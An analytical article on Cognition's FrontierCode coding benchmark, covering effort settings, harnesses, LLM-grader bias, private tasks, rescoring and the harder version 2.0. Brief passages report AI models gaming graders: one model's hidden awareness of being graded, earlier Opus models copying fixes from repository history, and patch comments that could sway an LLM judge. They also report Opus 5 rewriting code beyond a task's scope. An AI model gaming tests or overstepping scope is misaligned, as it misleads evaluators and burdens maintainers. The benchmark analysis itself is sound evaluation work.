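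For first place, the available figures support him, because Opus 4.8's lead is slightly larger when both models run at xhigh.

Another simple rule would be to run every model at its maximum setting. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of very long programming and research tasks that uses this rule. The rule probably would not have changed FrontierCode's winner either. The newsletter Critical Insights describes a chart on which Opus 4.8's score dips only slightly between the xhigh and max settings, which leaves it far ahead of GPT-5.5.

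A more serious problem is that the ranking doesn't account for the time, tokens or money each model used. One reader objected that Anthropic's "medium" might involve several times as much thinking as OpenAI's, so a fair test would give the models equal time or equal tokens. Another pointed out that an absurdly expensive model could top this kind of ranking and still be useless. swyx replied that the launch post's second chart and several later ones show tokens, dollars and steps as well as results. He added that "talking heads" only had the mental bandwidth for one dimension.

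That is a good answer for anyone who reads the whole post, but the headline ranking still leaves out cost. Raising GPT-5.5's effort until it used as many tokens as Opus 4.8 wouldn't have helped it on Diamond, because more effort barely changed its score. Opus 4.8 would have lost most or all of its lead at lower effort settings. It scored only about two points above GPT-5.5's best result at low effort and slightly below it at medium.

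### Claude Code and Codex

The launch post doesn't name the harness behind each score. When a reader asked, swyx replied that the published numbers came from "house" harnesses, such as Codex for GPT and Claude Code for Opus. The leaderboard therefore compares Opus 4.8 in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The usual worry about a shared harness is that it handicaps models trained to use different tools. Cognition avoided this problem for GPT-5.5 by using Codex. In CAIS's tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's models scored between about 4 points (GPT-5.4) and 25 points (GPT-5) lower with the plainer Terminus-2 than with Codex.

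Claude models seem to depend less on having their own harness. CAIS measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 51.4% in Terminus-2, compared with the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own test. These results are for older models on another benchmark, but they suggest that moving both FrontierCode leaders to a plain shared harness would have hurt GPT-5.5 more. The choice of harness therefore probably doesn't explain Opus 4.8's lead.

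According to swyx, models benefit less from their own company's harness than people think, and each model sometimes did better in another company's. He gave no figures. Cognition picked each model's best effort level, but if swyx is right, the company's own harness wasn't always the best one for its model.

The choice of harness is least clear for models whose developers don't have their own. One reader asked what counted as the in-house harness for MiniMax, which hadn't released one, and got no reply. According to Epoch AI, some models in the later version of the benchmark ran in mini-SWE-agent or Devin. This makes comparisons between them and the leaders less direct.

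### The language model that grades the patches

Lu and colleagues don't name the LLM that judges roughly 60% of FrontierCode's criteria or report how often its verdicts match those of the maintainers who wrote the criteria. Maintainers validated every criterion, according to swyx, but an LLM could still misapply a clear criterion to a new patch.

An LLM grader may also show self-preference, meaning that it favors work by its own model family, for example because the code resembles what it would have written. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 includes a test for this in the part about how far to trust the company's safety assessment. If a Claude model graded FrontierCode, self-preference could have helped Opus 4.8. If a GPT model did, Opus 4.8 may have won despite it.

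The non-blockers barely affected the ranking, so grader bias could have decided the order of the top two only through the blockers.

At xhigh, about 36 of Opus 4.8's 250 patches passed, against 16 of GPT-5.5's. Grading errors could account for that gap only if the grader wrongly failed 20 of GPT-5.5's 234 failed patches, or about one in 12, without making the same mistake on Opus 4.8's. A grader that was equally harsh to both models would lower both scores without changing their order.

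An error rate of one in 12 is conceivable, because mistakes accumulate when a patch must pass several blockers. Suppose five of a task's blockers depend on an LLM, and the LLM wrongly fails a good patch 3% of the time on each. The chance that a good patch fails at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. But Anthropic describes the blockers as mostly hidden tests, which makes such errors less likely. A general error rate also isn't the same as a bias against one company's model.

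Models can also learn to produce what a grader rewards. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic found signs of this while training Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, the model showed unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24% of episodes. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model hedged less and made fewer remarks about its own transparency, but its solutions were essentially unchanged.

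FrontierCode partly protects against this kind of presentation because the LLM reads the patch and not the model's closing message to the user. Comments in the code are part of the patch, though, and could still influence the LLM.

Cognition could test for bias fairly easily by regrading the same patches with LLMs from two or three companies and checking whether the ranking changed. It could also ask maintainers to grade a sample without telling them which model wrote each patch. This would provide the missing rate of agreement between LLM and human graders.

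### Private tasks

Because the tasks are private, nobody outside Cognition can repeat the test. Lu and colleagues write that they don't currently plan to release the tasks but are opening the evaluation to all model developers. But when a Hacker News reader asked whether Cognition planned to release the tasks publicly, swyx answered "yep".

The two statements conflict. In another comment, swyx predicted that "frontiercode public" would saturate very quickly and said he wanted funding for a private version based on real enterprise customers' problems. He may have been expecting a partial release or describing his own hopes for the project. The launch post better reflects the company's position in June.

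The FrontierCode scores that others have published don't independently confirm Cognition's. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard data. Anthropic's system card gives Opus 4.8 the same scores as Cognition on both Diamond and Main. Two separate sets of runs would be unlikely to match to a tenth of a point twice, so the figures probably come from the same runs. An outside evaluator could rerun the models without making the tasks public, and swyx said he hoped to arrange this with a "prominent" evaluator he didn't name.

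The tasks are private, but their repositories are open source, so a model with internet access might find the original change or a discussion of it. Cognition addressed this in version 1.1 by giving a score of zero to runs that had used the internet unfairly.

### Cognition's commercial interests

Cognition sells Devin, trains its own software-engineering models and was ranking models from two of its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The poor result of its own model, SWE-1.6, is some evidence that Cognition didn't favor itself, but it doesn't show whether the test was fair between the two suppliers.

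Cognition had ties to the AI companies before FrontierCode. In October 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked Cognition to test models before release on an earlier private benchmark, Junior Dev. The benchmark consisted of problems a junior developer might meet, mostly changes to existing code, in several programming languages. Cognition gave the companies scores and told them about specific weaknesses, such as trouble with text-heavy questions. Its president, Russell Kaplan, said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's models, and that the gaps between companies were narrowing.

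Claude models thus led both of Cognition's benchmarks, perhaps because they are better at the work Cognition cares about. Years of using them may also have shaped Cognition's idea of good code. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, according to *Working at the frontier* (2026), an Anthropic customer story in which he praises Claude Fable 5. Open-source maintainers wrote the FrontierCode rubrics, which limits the influence of Cognition's taste, but Cognition's researchers reviewed every task.

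None of this shows that Cognition tilted the results towards Anthropic. OpenAI is a supplier too and had the same access to Junior Dev. The launch post also says that GPT-5.5 offers the better balance of cost and ability, which a post meant to promote Claude would probably have left out.

Early access would matter more than general goodwill, because a company that received detailed feedback on FrontierCode tasks while training a model could have improved the model on exactly what the benchmark measures. Junior Dev shows that Cognition had given such feedback before, but there is no evidence that any company received it for FrontierCode before June. Cognition could clear this up by publishing which companies' unreleased models it ran on the tasks before the launch and what it told those companies about the results.

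## June to December 2026: new leaders, rescoring and a harder version

Claude Opus 4.8 held first place for one day. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3% on Diamond, more than twice Opus 4.8's 13.4%. By late July Cognition had rescored the benchmark, which raised Opus 4.8's score on Main by 12 points. In October Cognition published a harder set of tasks.

### Claude Fable 5

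Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's system card, at xhigh effort it passed 30.2% of its attempts on Diamond, and it scored 46.3% on Main with a pass rate of 48.8%. Some secondary reports mix up the two sets. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Fable 5's Main score, 0.463, next to a description of Diamond. The Decoder gives the correct Diamond score, 29.3%.

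Subtracting Diamond from Main as before gives Fable 5 about 63% on the middle 50 tasks, against 55% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the middle tasks and 16 points higher on the hardest.

Opus 4.8 had needed high effort to beat GPT-5.5 clearly. Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort level, so its lead depended much less on the effort setting.

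Fable 5's score may include some work by Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about certain subjects, such as cybersecurity, they pass it to Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of Anthropic's runs on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Anthropic gives no figure for FrontierCode, but any switches probably lowered the score, since Opus 4.8 is the weaker model.

The timing also suggests that Fable 5 was run on the benchmark before the model was released. Anthropic published its results at several effort levels one day after Cognition announced the benchmark. The tasks are private, so Cognition probably ran the model itself, as it later did for Claude Opus 5. If so, it may already have known of a better model when it published a leaderboard with Opus 4.8 in first place.

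Anthropic soon suspended access to Fable 5. On 26 June, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Fable 5 was still offline under a US government export-control directive. Until Anthropic restored access, Opus 4.8 was again the highest-scoring publicly available model on FrontierCode.

### Version 1.1 and the internet rule

FrontierCode 1.1 was in use by 24 July. It still had 150 tasks, but Cognition reported scores only for Main and Extended, according to Epoch AI. Version 1.1 therefore has no equivalent of the 13.4% score that was widely reported in June.

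Under the new version's internet rule, a model may go online for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

On Larder's egg bug, a model could look up how Python's `round` function works, but it couldn't open Larder's merged pull request and copy the fix. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as a model visiting Larder's page to read the documentation and finding the corrected code in the current version of the same file.

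Programmers look things up all the time, and FrontierCode is supposed to resemble their work, so cutting off the internet would be simpler but less realistic. Unrestricted access would be worse, because it would invite copying like that seen on SWE-bench Pro. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that agents with internet access and the ability to run code have many unintended ways to solve a test.

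### Why the scores rose and the lead shrank

Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on Main in version 1.1, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The card has no figure for GPT-5.5. An unofficial copy of Cognition's table lists GPT-5.5 at 43.0%, and the asterisks below mark that score as less certain.

| | Main, June version | Main, version 1.1 | Rise in points | Share of missing marks recovered |
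|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3% | 53.5% | 7.2 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | 12.2 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 43.0%* | 17.5* | 23%* |

The internet rule can't have caused these rises, because it can only turn a positive score into zero. Cognition must have changed something else, and there are some clues in the scores.

Opus 4.8's score on Extended rose from 51.8% to 59.6%. If each set kept the same tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 85.8% on the easiest 50 (3 × 59.6 − 2 × 46.5), almost the same as its 86.8% in June, so the whole improvement came from the 100 hardest tasks.

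Faulty grading could produce this pattern. If a rubric rejects good patches, every model does badly on the task, and the task looks hard. Sorting by difficulty would then put many of the faulty tasks in Main, and repairing them would raise scores there but not on the easiest tasks. Every model's score on Terminal-Bench also rose, by 6 to 12 points, after its maintainers fixed 31% of the tasks, according to a post on X quoted by the link site Backlist.

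Changes in how the models ran could also be responsible. Anthropic had reported 74.6% for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 82.7% after switching to a harness with fewer timeouts. Longer or more reliable runs would probably also help most on hard tasks, so we can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right.

If the unofficial figure is correct, Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on Main shrank from 8.8 points in June to 3.5 after the rescoring. Opus 4.8 had scored a third more than GPT-5.5, and now scored only 8% more. The smaller lead is at most about one standard error, too little to show that either model is better.

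The gap was bound to shrink somewhat, because the weaker model had more marks to recover. But if GPT-5.5 had recovered 19% of its missing marks, as Opus 4.8 did, the gap would still be about 7 points, so the changes must have helped GPT-5.5 more. The June rubrics may have rejected more of its good patches, for example because it chose names that didn't match those in the hidden tests.

The internet rule may also have lowered Opus 4.8's score more than GPT-5.5's. Datacurve had caught two earlier Opus models looking up fixes on SWE-bench Pro, but had never caught GPT-5.5 doing so. The Opus models found the fixes in the repository's history, not online. The number of runs that Cognition set to zero for each model would show how much the rule affected the scores.

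The rescoring narrowed gaps between Claude models as well. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on Main fell from 12 points to 7.

### July: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July. The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) include SWE-bench Pro but not FrontierCode, even though OpenAI had reported the day before that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken.

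Cognition ran Sol on version 1.1, and Anthropic reported the results along with those for Claude Opus 5 later in the month:

| | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | – | 80% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 59.0% |

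Sol was a point ahead of Opus 4.8 on both FrontierCode sets, nearly 14 points ahead on DeepSWE and almost 5 points behind on Pro. Opus 5 practically tied with Fable 5 on Main at half the price per token. An early-access customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* said the same about FrontierCode and mentioned using the model in Devin, so the customer was probably Cognition.

The easiest third of the benchmark no longer distinguished these models. Sol scored about 87% on it, Opus 4.8 86% and Opus 5 84%, calculated by the usual subtraction.

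### Why more effort hurt Opus 5

Opus 5 scored best on FrontierCode at medium effort, and its scores declined above high effort. Anthropic attributes the decline to the model's tendency at those levels to do more than the task requires, such as reorganising nearby code. FrontierCode penalises changes outside the scope of the task, even good ones.

On the egg bug, Opus 5 at medium might fix only the rounding, while at max it might also rewrite Larder's unit conversions because they were untidy. Even if the rewrite was an improvement, it could be unwelcome, because the maintainer would have to review a lot of code that she hadn't asked anyone to change.

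When Anthropic added a short instruction to stay within the task's scope, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic concluded that the drop was "not primarily a model limitation", but reported the scores from runs without the instruction.

That conclusion is fair if the question is whether Opus 5 can write a focused patch. But FrontierCode also tests whether a model can work out what a maintainer wants without being told, and Opus 5 often failed to do this at high effort. A team can fix the problem by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, but a team that doesn't know about it would pay for more tokens and get patches that are harder to merge.

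### October: many models close together

LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* has scores that the site copied from Cognition's data file on 5 October. Cognition later published the same figures for five of the models, so the copy seems reliable. These are the seven highest scores from the file:

| | Main, version 1.1 | Best effort level | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | medium | Claude Code |
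| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | max | Codex |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.1% | xhigh | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | medium | Claude Code |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.2% | medium | Codex |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | max | Devin |
| GPT-6 Sol | 49.3% | max | Codex |

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best at medium, as Opus 5 did, although nobody has shown that they had the same trouble with scope.

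By the end of October at least 14 models had beaten Opus 4.8's 46.5% on Main, but the best of them scored only 8 points higher. Fable 5.1 scored below the original Fable 5. Cognition's own SWE-1.6 had been among the weakest models in June, but its SWE-2 was now close to the leaders.

### The forecast of 80%

In June swyx forecast that scores on Main would pass 80% within a year. The top score at the time was 34.3%.

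The best score had reached 54.6% by October, but much of the increase came from the rescoring. On version 1.1, the best score rose by only 1.1 points between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in October, or about 0.3 points a month. To reach 80% by June 2027, it would have to rise by more than 3 points a month.

A straight line is a poor guide to future scores because one release can bring a large jump, as when Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 7 points. Still, four models from two companies finished between 53.3% and 54.6%. They may have been about equally good, or the remaining tasks may include some that a reasonable patch can't pass. SWE-bench Verified had such tasks, and OpenAI's audit implied a fair maximum of 83.6%. If version 1.1 has a similar limit below 80%, the forecast won't come true even if models improve.

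The question may never get a clear answer, because Cognition's public leaderboard has moved on to version 2.0.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. The company grades patches in largely the same way as before. The main differences are:

- The tasks come from 55% more repositories, and they now include security patches and performance improvements.
- The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger.
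- Tasks have 43% more blockers.
- The rubrics put more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that a careful programmer could infer from it and from the code.

One kind of thoroughness criterion requires the model to fix every instance of a bug. Suppose Larder's shopping list has its own copy of the faulty line, so that half a recipe's eggs disappear from the list too. The issue mentions only the recipe page, so a patch that corrects only that page does what the user asked and would pass a SWE-bench test written for the issue. It could still fail a FrontierCode 2.0 rubric for leaving the same bug in the shopping list.

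This makes the problem that Opus 5 had at high effort harder. The issue mentions neither fixing the shopping list, which is thorough, nor rewriting the unit conversions, which goes too far. Telling a model to do less, or to do more, would help with one kind of criterion and hurt with the other. The model has to judge which extra changes the maintainer would consider part of the job.

Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists features the model can leave out, specifies the exact version of NetworkX used for comparison, requires a 5,000-fold speedup on networks of a stated size and describes the hidden tests. Such a task can be extremely hard, but the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants.

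Cognition also checked the tasks more rigorously. The reference solution now differs from the project's original PR in 80% of tasks, up from 60%, and the checks often found subtle faults in the original code. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already adopted, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Copying the original PR may now be less useful, since the copied patch would contain any fault that the new rubric checks for.

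### Results on version 2.0

Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best effort level. The last column is a rough estimate of what each model would have scored if the extra blockers had been the only change.

| | Maker | Main, version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Estimate from extra blockers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 54.6% | 45.5% | 42% |
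| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53.3% | 42.8% | 41% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 47.6% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 47.5% | 26.3% | 34% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 47.0% | 24.3% | 34% |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 50.0% | 23.9% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 43.9% | 19.3% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44.2% | 17.7% | 31% |

Suppose a task has 10 blockers and a model has a 94% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all 10 is 0.94¹⁰, or 54%. With 43% more blockers, the task has about 14, and the same model's chance falls to 0.94¹⁴, or 42%. The estimate for any model is therefore its old score raised to the power of 1.43.

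Opus 5.5 and Astra did slightly better than the estimate, so the extra blockers could explain their whole decline. The other six did 6 to 13 points worse than the estimate. The extra blockers account for only about half to two-thirds of their decline, and the larger tasks or the thoroughness criteria may explain the rest.

The calculation assumes that blockers are independent and no harder than before. But a patch based on a misunderstanding of the task will fail several at once, so extra blockers probably have a smaller effect than the estimate suggests. Other factors would then have to explain even more of the decline.

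Cognition says that version 2.0 separates models more clearly, and for most of the table it does. The eight scores span 28 points, compared with 11 on version 1.1. The top two are still close, with Opus 5.5 leading Astra by 2.7 points. If version 2.0 has about as many tasks as the 150 in version 1.1, this lead is only about one standard error, even on the favourable assumption that all the runs are independent.

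The models' order changed very little, except that SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Kimi and DeepSeek also swapped places, but they had been only 0.3 points apart. Cognition owns the benchmark, so it might have tuned SWE-2 to the kind of work in the earlier version by repeatedly checking the model against it, even without training on the tasks. There is no direct evidence of this, and DeepSeek and Kimi lost about as many points. SWE-2 may also just be better at small changes than large ones. Either way, Cognition published a result that made its own model look worse.

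Cognition now plots scores against the average dollar cost of a run, which is more useful than the token counts that readers argued over in June. Opus 5.5 is the best choice among the expensive models, and the cheaper ones include OpenAI's Luna and Sol models and Anthropic's Haiku. Cognition says GPT-6.1 Sol is especially good value and sees a lot of room for improvement in open-source models, particularly Western ones.

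### Comparing scores from different versions

Opus 5 scored 53.4% on Main under version 1.1 in July, about 7 points above Opus 4.8's 46.5% on the same subset and version. Opus 4.8's June score of 13.4% was for Diamond under the original grading, so comparing it with Opus 5's score would wrongly suggest a fourfold improvement in less than two months.

Version 2.0 is harder, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, below Opus 4.8's earlier 46.5%, but was 8 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 1.1.

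No formula reliably converts scores from one version to another, because the changes affected models so differently. From version 1.1 to 2.0, Opus 5.5's score fell by about a sixth and Kimi K3's by three-fifths. An estimate of Opus 4.8's score on version 2.0 would depend heavily on which of those two models it resembled.
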